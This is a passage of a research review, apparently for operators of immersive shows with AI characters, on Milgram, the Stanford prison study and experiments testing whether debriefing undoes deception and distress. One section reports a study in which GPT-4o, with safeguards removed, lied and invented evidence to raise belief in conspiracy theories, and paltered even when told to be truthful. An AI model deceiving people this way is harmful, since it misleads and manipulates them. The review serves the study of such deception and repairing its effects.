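Kaposi and David Sumeghy have since examined 136 recordings for a study in *Political Psychology*, as Petrova reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026). Participants were supposed to follow five steps for each shock: ask a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Those who went to 450 volts broke this routine in 48.4 per cent of their sequences, compared with 30.6 per cent, before they stopped, for those who eventually quit. The most common violation among obedient participants was reading the next question over the learner's screams, when he could not have heard it.

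Williams rarely corrected them. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that his silence may have worked as coercive control, because the rules had collapsed while the demand for shocks continued. The tapes do not show why people skipped steps, which could have been due to stress, forgetfulness or an attempt to cope. Any of these would be a reason to check on a participant who is rushing through the steps, even one who has not complained.

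### Why being glad does not rule out harm

If 1.3 per cent of all 780 participants were sorry they took part, that would be about ten people. The survey has several weaknesses as evidence about harm. The questionnaire arrived with the report that explained the deception, so many people answered just after learning that they had not hurt anyone, and some of their gladness may have been relief. The report also came from Milgram and explained why the research mattered.

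Macmillan's textbook suggests that participants may by then have reduced their cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. Someone who has apparently tortured a stranger has a strong motive to believe it was worthwhile. Milgram suspected that participants were still justifying what they had done.

People can also be glad of an experience that harmed them. Winer was "boiling with anger" for days. He came to admire Milgram once he understood the study, but never forgave him. Another participant decided because of the experiment to apply for conscientious objector status, which kept him from being sent to Vietnam, so he had good reason to be glad whatever he felt in the laboratory. To measure harm, Milgram would have needed to ask about things like sleep, anxiety and guilt, and to ask the same questions of people who had taken an ordinary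 memory test. A theatre that asks departing visitors whether they enjoyed the evening doesn't measure harm either.

The evidence that the study did cause harm is also weak in places. Brannigan was largely persuaded by Perry but calls her evidence anecdotal. Perry could not survey former participants systematically after fifty years, and she had access to recordings of only 140 sessions. People who were still upset may have been more willing to talk. Elms, who confirmed the gaps in the debriefing, still told the Yale Daily News that he considered the experiment ethically sound.

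The evidence that researchers failed to debrief most participants is much stronger than the evidence on the extent of any lasting harm. Transcripts and questionnaires from the time record what debriefing took place, but nobody followed the participants closely enough to establish how many suffered or for how long.

### How many people believed the shocks were real

Milgram reported that 80 per cent of participants fully or probably believed the shocks were real, but this includes the 24 per cent who had some doubts, so only a little over half were fully convinced. Perry points out that two-thirds of those who were fully convinced defied the experimenter, and told PsyPost (2019) that people who thought the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to refuse. The underlying paper, *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, draws on an unpublished analysis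 by one of Milgram's assistants. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, fully convinced participants gave lower shocks on average than those with doubts.

Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram in the Scientific American article *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They find that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and ask why people would be so upset if they knew the shocks were fake.

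Part of the dispute is about how much more often full believers defied the experimenter. The figure of two-thirds for them is higher than the 56 per cent across the versions that Haslam and colleagues pooled, but not dramatically so. The answers are also hard to trust, because people gave them after learning that the shocks were fake, and those who had obeyed had an obvious reason to remember being suspicious. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz avoided the long delay by studying interviews from immediately after the sessions. According to the British Psychological Society, most participants in these interviews were also sceptical, though they already had a motive to excuse themselves.

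Milgram's participants may have trusted Yale more than they believed the story they were told. Griggs and Whitehead describe a 1965 study in which 84 per cent of people who knew they were in an experiment would perform apparently dangerous tasks, such as retrieving a coin from what looked like nitric acid. They assumed that things were not as they seemed. Visitors to a frightening show similarly assume that the theatre would not let anything terrible happen.

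Russell argues that many of Milgram's participants were unsure whether the shocks were real. A wall hid the learner, so even a sceptic could not be certain. One man in the version with friends said he did not believe in the shocks, but when Williams invited him to carry on if that was so, he replied, "I can't take that chance."

An operator should therefore also debrief people who were not completely fooled. A visitor who is fairly sure that the interrogator is lying about the friend can still spend half an hour worrying that the claim might be true.

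Russell also identifies a conflict in Milgram's position. Participants' visible distress was the best sign that the deception had worked, so the people responsible for their welfare had a reason to want them upset. Producers of a horror show face much the same conflict, because a visitor who comes out shaking is evidence that the show worked.

### Burger's safeguards

In 2009 Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, published a partial replication called *Replicating Milgram*. ABC News funded the study and broadcast footage from it. Burger kept the basic deception but ended every session at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. According to The Artful Parent (2026), 70 per cent of Burger's participants were prepared to continue past that point, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's equivalent version.

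In Milgram's original study, 33 of 40 people went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79 per cent) reached 450. Burger could therefore stop the replication early and estimate how many people would have gone to the end, without making anyone listen to the screams. This is still an estimate, since nobody in the replication had the chance to go further.

Burger's article describes the other precautions. After a telephone screening, clinical psychologists interviewed 123 people and excluded 47 (38 per cent) as possibly vulnerable. Staff told the remaining participants at least three times that they could leave whenever they liked and keep their $50. The sample shock, which shows the teacher that the machine works, was 15 volts instead of Milgram's 45. The experimenter was a clinical psychologist, instructed to stop immediately if he saw signs of excessive stress. Within seconds of the end, participants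 learned that the shocks were fake and met the learner, who was unharmed.

Burger kept the four prods, including the claim that the teacher has no choice. Griggs and Whitehead note that none of his participants continued after hearing it. The repeated promise that they could leave may have helped them refuse, though Milgram's participants also tended to resist direct orders. An AI jailer can tell a visitor that there is no way out if a real person has already told the visitor how to leave.

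We can't tell from the replication which of these measures mattered most, because Burger used them all together with only 70 participants. Screening is the hardest to copy, since few theatres could afford to turn away 38 per cent of their customers. Stopping early, repeating that people may leave and telling them the truth within seconds are much easier, and Milgram could have done all three in 1961.

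### The Stanford prison superintendent

Burger's experimenter had to apply pressure and watch for distress at the same time, which a clinician with clear orders may manage during a short session. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo tried to do both for days in the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, which CP24's *A Netflix reality show evokes one of history's most controversial scientific experiments* (2026) revisits. Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 male students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a university basement. The prisoners did not know that real police would arrest them at home. Within 36 hours one of them had an apparent breakdown, and after a rebellion the guards stripped prisoners and locked them in a dark closet.

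Zimbardo led the research and also played the prison's superintendent, so when a prisoner asked to leave, the person responsible for his welfare was also playing a character whose job was to keep the prison running. Zimbardo planned for the study to last two weeks but stopped it after six days. By his own account, he did so after Christina Maslach, a visiting psychologist who had no part in the prison, objected.

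Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, searched the archive and interviewed 15 participants. He found that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, although Zimbardo had long presented the guards' cruelty as their own response to the situation. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* describes recordings of the research team, which was supposed to protect people from such treatment, persuading reluctant guards to be more aggressive.

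Le Texier also found that participants were almost never completely immersed in the situation, which suggests that some of the apparent suffering was acting. This made it harder for Zimbardo, who was himself playing the prison superintendent, to judge whether a screaming prisoner was in real distress.

A theatre could recreate this arrangement by instructing a single language model both to keep the visitor talking until they give a name and to end the scene if they seem distressed. A person or separate system with no role in the story and no goal of getting a confession should decide whether to stop.

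## Experiments on whether debriefing works

Milgram assumed that a few minutes of reassurance would repair any harm his experiment had done. Later researchers have tested debriefing in controlled experiments. They deceive or upset a group of people, then debrief some of them before measuring beliefs or mood and the rest afterward. If debriefing works, the people debriefed before the measurement should resemble people who were never deceived or upset. By that standard, debriefing has corrected false beliefs fairly well but has often failed to make upset people feel better.

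### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, showed that a belief can survive a debriefing. Their participants, 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly to test their sensitivity to other people. The researchers told participants that they had done well or badly, then explained that these results had been assigned at random. Those told they had done badly still rated their ability lower than those told they had done well.

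In the second experiment, observers overheard both the false result and the correction, and they too kept their first impression of the person taking the test, so injured pride cannot be the whole explanation. A longer "process" debriefing, in which the researchers also discussed belief perseverance, generally corrected participants' views of themselves.

Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, describes a 2007 replication by McFarland and colleagues, who added a third version of the debriefing. In it, they told participants that the score was false and that the test was a sham that measured no ability. McFarland's team suspected that people who learn only that their score was fake keep wondering about their real score and use the fake one as a starting point for guessing it. The new version corrected beliefs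 better than the process debriefing, and it was the only version that stopped people brooding about the result afterwards.

The interrogation show could easily make the mistake that McFarland's version avoids. Suppose the character tells a visitor that most people hold out longer before giving a name. If staff say afterwards only that the character made this up, the visitor may still wonder how long most people hold out. Staff should also explain that the theatre doesn't time anyone and that the scene can't measure loyalty.

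It can be reasonable to hold on to a discredited belief. Miketta points out that someone who corrects their own lie has admitted to lying, so the listener has little reason to trust the second statement more than the first. This is another argument against letting a character claim that the show has ended. A visitor who has already heard one false ending has good reason to doubt the real one, just when staff need to be believed.

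### Naming the lie

An operator can correct a falsehood by naming it or by saying in general terms that some of what people heard was untrue. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) compared these approaches. In its second experiment, 439 students watched a video of a theft online and answered questions about it. For some, the questions included two false details. They said that the thief took a camera, when it was a wallet, and that a woman's grey jacket was red. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to no debriefing, a typical one or an enhanced one. The typical version disclosed that the study had contained misinformation. The enhanced version explained how memory errors arise, assured people that such errors are normal, and named the camera as false, but deliberately left out the jacket.

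About a week later, the students took the memory test again. Among those who had originally accepted the camera, 76 per cent still accepted it without a debriefing, 65 per cent after the typical one and 18 per cent after the enhanced one. For the jacket, the figures were 77, 78 and 74 per cent. These percentages are rough because each group contained only about 70 misled students, not all of whom had accepted the false details. But the contrast within the enhanced group is hard to dismiss, because the same people read the same explanation of memory errors and corrected only the error mentioned in it.

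This is a problem for anyone using AI characters, because a language model may generate several lies during the conversation that aren't in any script, and a standard debriefing text can't name them. The theatre therefore needs a transcript, and a person or program to find the lies in it before the visitor leaves. It can still delete the transcript after the debriefing if the visitor wants.

Specific corrections have also worked on false news stories, though less completely. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 readers of an Irish news site a week after showing them invented stories about COVID-19. In the original debriefing, the researchers had shown each false story again, said they had made it up, and given the facts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average rating of how true the false stories were fell from 28.9 to 20.6. They also rated these debunked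 stories slightly lower than false stories they were seeing for the first time.

Greene and Murphy debriefed every participant because they did not want anyone to leave misinformed in the middle of the pandemic. They therefore had no undebriefed group for comparison, and some of the decline may be due to the week that passed. After a second debriefing, 21.6 per cent of participants still believed the story that the developers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a company known for misusing personal data, compared with between 5 and 7 per cent for the other stories.

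People were also more likely to say they remembered hearing a debunked story somewhere than a new one. For an invented report about vaccine complications, 7.1 per cent said so when the story had been debunked and 2.1 per cent when it was new. Some had apparently remembered the story but forgotten its source, although they mostly no longer believed it. Longer follow-ups are rarer. *Fool me twice* (2020) followed up 630 people six months after a study of invented political news. Greene and Murphy report that returning participants were less likely than newcomers to claim to remember the false stories they had seen.

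### False memories of one's own life

A lie about a visitor's friend is more personal than a news story, and the closest test of a lie that personal concerns childhood memories. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, obtained details of 123 people's childhoods from relatives, usually their mothers. They used these details to write a false account of each participant getting lost in a shop at age five, and discussed it with the participant in two video interviews. By the end, 13.8 per cent said they remembered the event, and another 52 per cent believed it had happened without remembering it.

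The interviewer then explained slowly that the research team had invented the event, and why. Immediately afterwards, 6.8 per cent still believed it had happened, and three days later 8 per cent of those who replied did. The share who had a memory of the event fell more slowly, from 13.8 per cent before the explanation to 11 per cent straight after it and 6 per cent at the follow-up. Most people who still had the memory no longer believed it. A different member of the team sent the follow-up survey, so that participants would be less likely to give answers to please an interviewer they had come to like.

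One participant who still believed in the event attributed this belief to the time spent on it, saying "my gut feeling is telling me yes". People with richer false memories were also more likely to keep them after the debriefing. A visitor who spends half an hour with an AI interrogator and supplies details about what the friend might have said and why is doing something similar. Designers can reduce the problem by having the character assert the betrayal without asking the visitor to imagine it.

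An earlier experiment by Oeberst and colleagues, which *Unringing the bell* summarises, makes the result less reassuring. They used stronger suggestion, including guided imagery and praise for any details participants produced. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter of participants still remembered or accepted the false event. Some of those events may really have happened, since the researchers chose plausible ones and parents can forget what happened.

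### The "I affirm" button

Corrections work less well on subjects about which people already have strong opinions. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) repeated two earlier studies of misinformation with 1,827 participants. False claims about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points, compared with a group that saw harmless material. Among people who had a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in that group.

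These figures suggest the debriefing removed about two-fifths of the effect, but the evidence is weak. The 5.9-point difference has a standard error of 3.6, so the debriefing may have removed none of the effect or most of it. The evidence that some of the effect remained is stronger. The same kind of debriefing worked more consistently when Clayton and colleagues tried it on non-political myths, such as toilets flushing in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

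The researchers then tried debriefing people earlier, which helped Democrats but had no reliable effect in the full sample. They also tested a combined version in two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 participants. It came soon after the false material and included a detailed fact-check, and participants had to click "I affirm" beside a statement that they knew they had seen false information for the purposes of research. This version improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

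Part of that improvement may come from the button. For people who had read that a Chinese laboratory created COVID-19, the statement they had to affirm included a sentence saying that no evidence supported this. They then answered a question about nearly the same claim. Someone who has just affirmed a sentence may repeat it to be consistent, or because the researchers have made clear which answer they want. Clayton and colleagues leave open whether people sincerely changed their minds and whether the change lasted. They also tested the parts of the new debriefing together, so their results don't show how much the fact-check would have achieved alone.

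The fact-check seems to have accounted for some of the effect. Greenspan and Loftus did not require participants to affirm anything, and naming the false detail still made a large difference a week later. Researchers could test this by giving half of a sample the fact-check without the button, then having someone unconnected with the study ask all the participants about the subject a few days later.

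Until someone does this, an operator can use a button, or a quiz such as the one Akbulut and colleagues used, to make sure that people have read the correction. Neither a click nor a correct answer should be treated as proof that they believe it, because a frightened visitor who wants to go home will agree to almost anything. Requiring agreement before visitors can leave is also a poor way to end a show about forced confessions, since it pressures them again.

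### When an AI corrects another AI

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of debriefing after deception by an AI. The 2,724 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as government involvement in the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They then discussed it by text with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sending up to ten messages. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory.

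For the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the researchers removed nearly all of the model's safeguards and gave it instructions that allowed it to lie and invent evidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in a theory rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent, and the participant wrote that everyone needed to stand up and help with change.

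The second experiment used the ordinary model with its safeguards in place. The safeguards made little difference, as arguing for a theory still raised belief by 11.9 points. In the third, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was meant to support, and belief rose by only 4.8 points. Some of this increase came from paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. An AI character can therefore still deceive people when its operator forbids it to say anything false.

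Every participant whose belief the AI's arguments had strengthened then went through a three-step debriefing. They first read a page explaining that the AI might have misled them. Next, they answered questions to check that they understood some of its statements were false. Finally, they began a second conversation with an AI, which had the full transcript of the first and instructions to rebut each false claim in detail, without judging the participant.

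In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 17.7 points. Costello and colleagues report that participants ended 5.8 points below where they had started. Subtracting the earlier increase from the reduction gives a drop of only 4 points, probably because the estimates come from different statistical models, but both calculations put belief below its starting point. In the second experiment, the ordinary model reduced belief by a similar amount, 14.6 points.

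These are the most encouraging figures in the literature for operators of AI characters, because they show that a system with a transcript can correct lies that nobody scripted. The first conversation may still have had some lasting effect, even though misled participants ended up believing the theory less than they did at the start. The corrective AI argued against the theory, and the experiments had already shown that such an argument lowers belief by about 12 points in people who haven't been misled. Misled participants ended below their starting point by less than that. The comparison is loose, since the two kinds of conversation had different instructions and lengths.

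The first conversation also changed attitudes beyond the chosen theory. Agreement that "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after the AI argued for a conspiracy, compared with 0.37 points after it argued against one. Belief in other conspiracy theories rose as well. Costello and colleagues measured both before the debriefing but not after, so it is unknown whether the debriefing reversed either change. Learning that an AI had lied might have reduced trust in AI, or a helpful second AI might have restored it.

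The researchers also didn't report any later follow-up. Participants gave their last rating right after the corrective conversation, when its arguments were fresh and its purpose was obvious. Every misled participant received all three steps, so the experiments can't show whether the page of text would have been enough without the AI.

The corrective AI could cite public facts about Kennedy, but in a theatre, no public record would show what a visitor's friend said in the next room. The visitor would have to take an AI's word for it just after an AI had lied to them, so the friend can give better evidence.

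### Moods that survive the truth

A debriefing can correct a false belief and still leave the person upset. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, Stefanie Miketta and Malte Friese tested this with Cyberball, a computer game in which a participant throws a ball back and forth with two players who seem to be people but are controlled by a program. In the version that excludes participants, each of the other players throws the participant the ball once and then never again. The game lasts about four minutes.

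The researchers ran two experiments, with 85 and 92 students. Half the students read the debriefing before rating their mood. The debriefing followed the style of McFarland's version and disclosed everything: the other players and their universities did not exist, and a program had decided who got the ball. All the students confirmed they fully understood that nobody had actually excluded them.

The debriefing did not restore their mood. In the second experiment, excluded students who had not yet read the debriefing scored 0.50 points lower than included students on a five-point scale of positive mood. Those who had read it scored 0.43 points lower. Results for negative mood were similar. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the two experiments combined still showed a clear difference between excluded and included students after the debriefing.

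The best explanation may be that the hurt never depended on a false belief. Other researchers have found that exclusion hurts even when people know beforehand that the other players are computers, so correcting that belief afterward would do little to reduce the hurt.

It is less clear how long the effect lasted. It persisted for more than one day according to the article's abstract, but for at least several hours according to the conclusion. Both statements are based on 52 people, 57 per cent of the second sample, who answered an online questionnaire after leaving. Half of them replied within 11 hours, but some much later replies raised the mean to 42 hours.

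The questionnaire also asked about thoughts and feelings since the experiment, so someone who answered three days later might have been describing the first evening. The study therefore supports lingering effects later the same day in at least some people, but provides little evidence about the second day. The effects were mild, with excluded students averaging 2.03 on a five-point scale and included students averaging 1.61.

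Miketta's thesis, which also contains the Cyberball work, reports five experiments in which the attacks were more personal. In one, students took what they thought was an intelligence test. The experimenter marked it with a red pen, expressed surprise at how few answers they had found, and gave them a fake journal article that put the average score at 7.2 out of 12. These students averaged 1.25. Other students got easy questions and no feedback on their performance.

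The debriefing explained that the test was fake and its questions unusually difficult. Students who had spent four minutes failing at the hard test rated their mood at an average of 3.29 out of 5, whether or not they had read the debriefing. The other students averaged 3.86 without a debriefing and 3.88 with one.

In the last two of these experiments, Miketta also tried debriefing people in person and asking them to write a self-affirming essay. Neither restored well-being. Miketta and Friese have since suggested that people who have been through Cyberball might write about times when they felt liked and included. This seems harmless and better suited to the distress of being excluded, but the self-affirming essay, the most similar task Miketta tested, did not work.

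The thesis also covers distress without deception. Participants watched film clips of accidents or extreme violence, of the kind researchers use to study trauma, and could then discuss the experience with the experimenter. Their symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell steeply but had not entirely disappeared by day 20. This is relevant to horror shows, whose audiences may keep remembering the images even though they know the violence is fictional.

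Feelings can even outlast the memory of what caused them. Miketta describes a 1985 experiment in which patients with severe amnesia saw photographs of faces paired with flattering or unflattering life stories. Twenty days later, they remembered nothing of the stories but still preferred the face that had come with the flattering one. Likewise, a visitor may accept that the friend said nothing and still feel a little cooler towards the friend afterwards.

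### How deceived participants fare overall

Most research deception is milder than this, and the average participant seems to cope well with it. Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (2013), in *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, compared misleading instructions, false feedback and unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter. The unprofessional behaviour damaged participants' mood and their trust in psychologists, while the misleading instructions and false feedback damaged neither.

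This seems to conflict with Miketta's results, because false feedback did lower mood in her experiments. The difference probably depends partly on how hurtful the feedback is, since hers concerned intelligence, attractiveness and likeability. For operators, the two sets of results suggest that a visitor may be unharmed by a lie about the plot but hurt for the rest of the day by a character's verdict on their worth. Staff who are offhand with visitors at the exit can also do harm that the deception itself did not.

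A good debriefing can also make participation more rewarding. In Greenspan and Loftus's second experiment, students rated how much they had learned at 3.0 out of 5 without a debriefing, 3.5 after the typical one and 4.0 after the enhanced one. They also rated the whole experience more highly. No participants in *Unringing the bell* withdrew their data after learning that the researchers had made up an event from their childhood. Fourteen people withdrew from Greenspan and Loftus's two studies, although the subject matter, a jacket and a stolen wallet, was less personal. A few people may mind a great deal even when average satisfaction is high or when participants generally say they are glad they took part, as Milgram's did.

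### Which features of a debriefing researchers have tested

Dehoaxing works best when someone names the falsehood, supplies the truth and, if a test or score was involved, explains that it measured nothing. The effect can last at least a week. Dehoaxing is less reliable for claims that fit what people already think, and some people will keep the false belief whatever they hear.

The evidence on desensitising is much worse. The debriefings tested after exclusion and personal criticism did not restore mood, even when they were complete and participants understood them. The experiments are small and come mainly from one research group, and most measurements followed within minutes, so a better method may exist. For now, operators can't justify a distressing scene by promising to repair the distress afterwards, so they have to limit it during the scene.

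| Feature | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that a score was random | Beliefs | Views of one's own ability still followed the false score (Ross and colleagues) |
| Explaining belief perseverance | Beliefs | Generally corrected people's views of themselves (Ross and colleagues) |
| Saying that the test itself was fake | Beliefs and mood | Corrected beliefs in McFarland's study; did not restore mood (Miketta) |
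| Naming the particular falsehood | Beliefs | 18 per cent still accepted it after a week, against 65 per cent after a typical debriefing (Greenspan and Loftus) |
| Debriefing earlier | Beliefs | No reliable benefit in the full sample (Clayton and colleagues) |
| Prompt fact-check with a required affirmation | Beliefs | Large immediate improvement; sincerity and duration unknown (Clayton and colleagues) |
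| AI conversation based on the transcript, after a text and a comprehension check | Beliefs | Belief fell below its starting point; no later follow-up (Costello and colleagues) |
| Explanation in person or by video | Beliefs and mood | Most false beliefs disappeared (Greene and colleagues); mood did not recover (Miketta) |
| Self-affirming essay | Mood | Did not restore well-being (Miketta) |

A theatre could test its own debriefing in the same way at little cost. For a month, staff would randomly assign half the visitors to complete a short questionnaire about mood and beliefs before the debriefing and the other half after it. If both groups reported being equally shaken, the theatre would know that its debriefing was not helping and that it needed to change the scene.

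## Experiments in which virtual and AI characters pressure or mislead people

Debriefing often fails to restore people's mood, and knowing that a character is artificial seems to spare them some distress, but less than an operator might hope. To test this, researchers have asked people to hurt virtual characters, which cannot be injured, and have had people excluded or given orders by machines, which cannot really despise them.

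### Giving shocks to a virtual learner

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, repeated Milgram's procedure at University College London with a learner who was obviously not a real person. Each participant sat in a small room with a virtual scene projected on the walls and floor, and gave an animated woman behind a partition a shock when she made a mistake in a memory test. Twenty-three of the 34 participants saw and heard her throughout. She complained more and more, said she had never agreed to this, and slumped forward at the second-to-last shock. The other 11 saw her only for a few seconds of introductions before the partition closed. After that, her answers appeared as text, and she never protested.

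All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Of the 23 who could see her, 17 gave all 20 and six withdrew early, though three of those six skipped only the last shock. These figures leave out another person, who stopped after five shocks. Twelve of the 23, including those who withdrew, said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. Slater's team had run virtual reality experiments with hundreds of people since the early 1990s, and only about five had withdrawn, all because the equipment made them feel sick.

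Among those who could see the learner, the average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 74 early in the test and 78 near the end. In the text group it rose from 78 to 82 and then fell back to 79. Skin conductance, which increases as people sweat, was also higher in the group that saw her, mainly around the later shocks. These signals show arousal and can't identify a feeling, but the participants' behaviour suggests concern. When the learner stared ahead without answering the 28th question, those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before announcing that her answer was incorrect, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of those who could see her read the question out again. One called "Hello?" to her several times and told the experimenter that she wasn't answering.

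Many participants said afterwards that their reactions had surprised them. One woman had to keep reminding herself that nobody real was being hurt. Knowing this protected her somewhat, but only with continued effort, which would be harder for someone also trying to answer an interrogator's questions.

The learner protested only to the group that could see her, so the experiment can't show whether written protests would also have upset people. That would be useful to know for AI characters that communicate by text. In a small pilot, three people tested a learner who was visible but showed no discomfort. One of them said he could see signs of it and felt uncomfortable continuing, which suggests that some people need very little prompting to become upset.

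Slater and colleagues describe the study as free of deception, and they were honest about the learner being virtual. But they told participants that the experiment tested whether "the infliction of discomfort" would help her remember, when her mistakes were scripted. No participant questioned this explanation, although it makes little sense.

The experimenter still applied some pressure. When participants asked what to do, he said that continuing would be best for the experiment, but in the same sentence he told them twice that they could stop whenever they wanted. After the session, participants rested for five minutes and answered interview questions. The partition then opened, and the learner said that nothing had happened and that she was fine. Before participants left, staff explained the purpose of the study and checked them for ill effects.

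### Why staying does not mean feeling fine

People who continue may still be troubled by what they are doing. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment with 40 male students, six of whom quit. In recordings, the students said the correct answer more loudly than the other options they read out. A control group of 20, who read the same words in the same virtual room with no learner present, did this less. Most of the students were thus trying to help the learner avoid shocks while still giving them. They also hesitated longer before the last two shocks, and reported more trembling, dizziness and other bodily signs of stress after the session than before it.

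The safeguards in this study would be easy to copy. The researchers told participants several times, in writing and aloud, that they could leave without giving a reason or losing any benefits. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used only the first of Milgram's prods, "Please continue". If the participant was still reluctant, she asked whether they wanted to quit, and ended the session if they said yes. Staff at the interrogation show could ask the same question when a visitor goes quiet, so that the visitor doesn't have to interrupt the scene to ask to leave.

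Neyret, Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, let participants end the session immediately from inside the scene by calling the real experimenter by name. Her name is hard to misinterpret in a setting full of talking characters, where a plea to one of them could be part of the role-play.

In one experiment at a university laboratory in Barcelona, 60 men first visited a virtual bar. Forty sat among a group of virtual men who harassed a woman, then relived the scene, half as another man in the group and half as the woman. The other 20 saw an empty bar. A week later, all 60 took part in a virtual version of Milgram's experiment, in which the men from the bar urged them to give shocks to a woman. Of the 20 who had relived the harassment as a man, 14 gave a high number of shocks, compared with 7 of the 20 who had relived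 it as the woman and 10 of the 20 who had seen the empty bar.

At the end, participants put the headset back on and met the learner, who told them that she was all right and had felt no pain. Most of them seemed relieved, which suggests that they had been somewhat worried about a woman they knew did not exist. The researchers delayed this scene until after the last questionnaire so that it would not affect the answers. A theatre has no questionnaire answers to protect, so it can reassure people straight away.

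The researchers had not expected reliving the harassment as a man to make participants more willing to give shocks. With 20 people in each group, the evidence that it did is modest. Their statistical model gave a probability of about 80 per cent that these men were less likely to stop early than those who had seen the empty bar. Because of this possible effect, the researchers invited the men back to relive the scene as the woman, but only five of the 20 came. Eleven of the 60 participants later answered a follow-up e-mail, and none reported anything negative. The experiment may therefore have affected how some men treat other people without upsetting the men themselves, and distress monitoring would miss that kind of harm.

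In the same study, participants who stopped early rated the events as much more real than those who continued did. Reminding visitors that a scene isn't real might therefore calm them but also make them more willing to go along with what a character wants. In the interrogation show, the friend next door is a real person, so a visitor who gives up the friend's name because "it's only a show" may regret it later. However, participants rated how real the events felt after giving the shocks, so those who went furthest had the same motive as Milgram's obedient participants to remember being unconvinced.

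### Exclusion, orders and advice from machines

People also react when a machine treats them badly. In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) used Cyberball, the ball-throwing game that Miketta and Friese later used to test debriefing. They told some participants that the other players were people and told the rest that a computer controlled the other players. Being left out reduced participants' sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence about as much in both groups. In a second experiment, being left out hurt even when the researchers told participants that the other players were following instructions about whom to throw to.

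These participants had no reason to take the exclusion personally, but they still felt it. This weakens the argument that an AI character's insults are harmless because everyone knows a program wrote them. However, Cyberball measures a brief reaction to a simple game, and a visitor who has come to enjoy a villain may react differently to an insult.

Some people will obey a robot, but apparently fewer than will obey a person. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba asked people to do the tedious and seemingly endless job of renaming computer files by hand. When participants wanted to stop, either a man in a lab coat or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. About 86 per cent kept going to the end for the man and 46 per cent for the robot. Fewer than 30 people took part, so these percentages are rough.

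Age may also affect whether people give in to pressure. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer and colleagues (2018) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. Children aged seven to nine often repeated the wrong answers given by a group of small robots, while adults ignored the robots. A studio that tests its characters only on adult staff could easily miss their effect on children.

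Adults are easier to influence when a machine gives reasons and the question has no obvious answer. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested this at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. The 165 participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some heard six actors on a video call give the same answer, which on 12 of the dilemmas went against prevailing moral norms. Others heard a robotic voice give these answers, either without explanation or with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A control group answered without influence.

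Participants conformed more to the AI when it gave reasons than when it did not. The difference was large (Cohen's d = 0.80, meaning the two averages were 0.8 standard deviations apart). The study found no clear difference between the AI with reasons and the human group, but with about 40 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate one. The paper is also inconsistent about its main measure. According to the paper, the reference answers came from the control group and answers close to them indicate conformity, but agreement with people under no influence should indicate independence.

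Participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the human group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent when the AI gave reasons and 0.8 per cent when it did not. People seem to have gone along with the group aloud to avoid its disapproval, and they had less reason to do this with a machine. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, which may be true, but they did not check whether the new opinions lasted.

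Between the start and end of the session, participants' negative feelings rose slightly and their positive feelings fell slightly. The changes were similar in every group, including the control group, so the most likely cause is spending about half an hour deciding who should die, rather than disagreement with an AI. In the interviews, though, some people who had faced the human group described anxiety and fear of judgement. An AI character may therefore cause less stress if it disagrees with a visitor in private than in front of other visitors, although the study did not test this.

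### Language models with hidden aims

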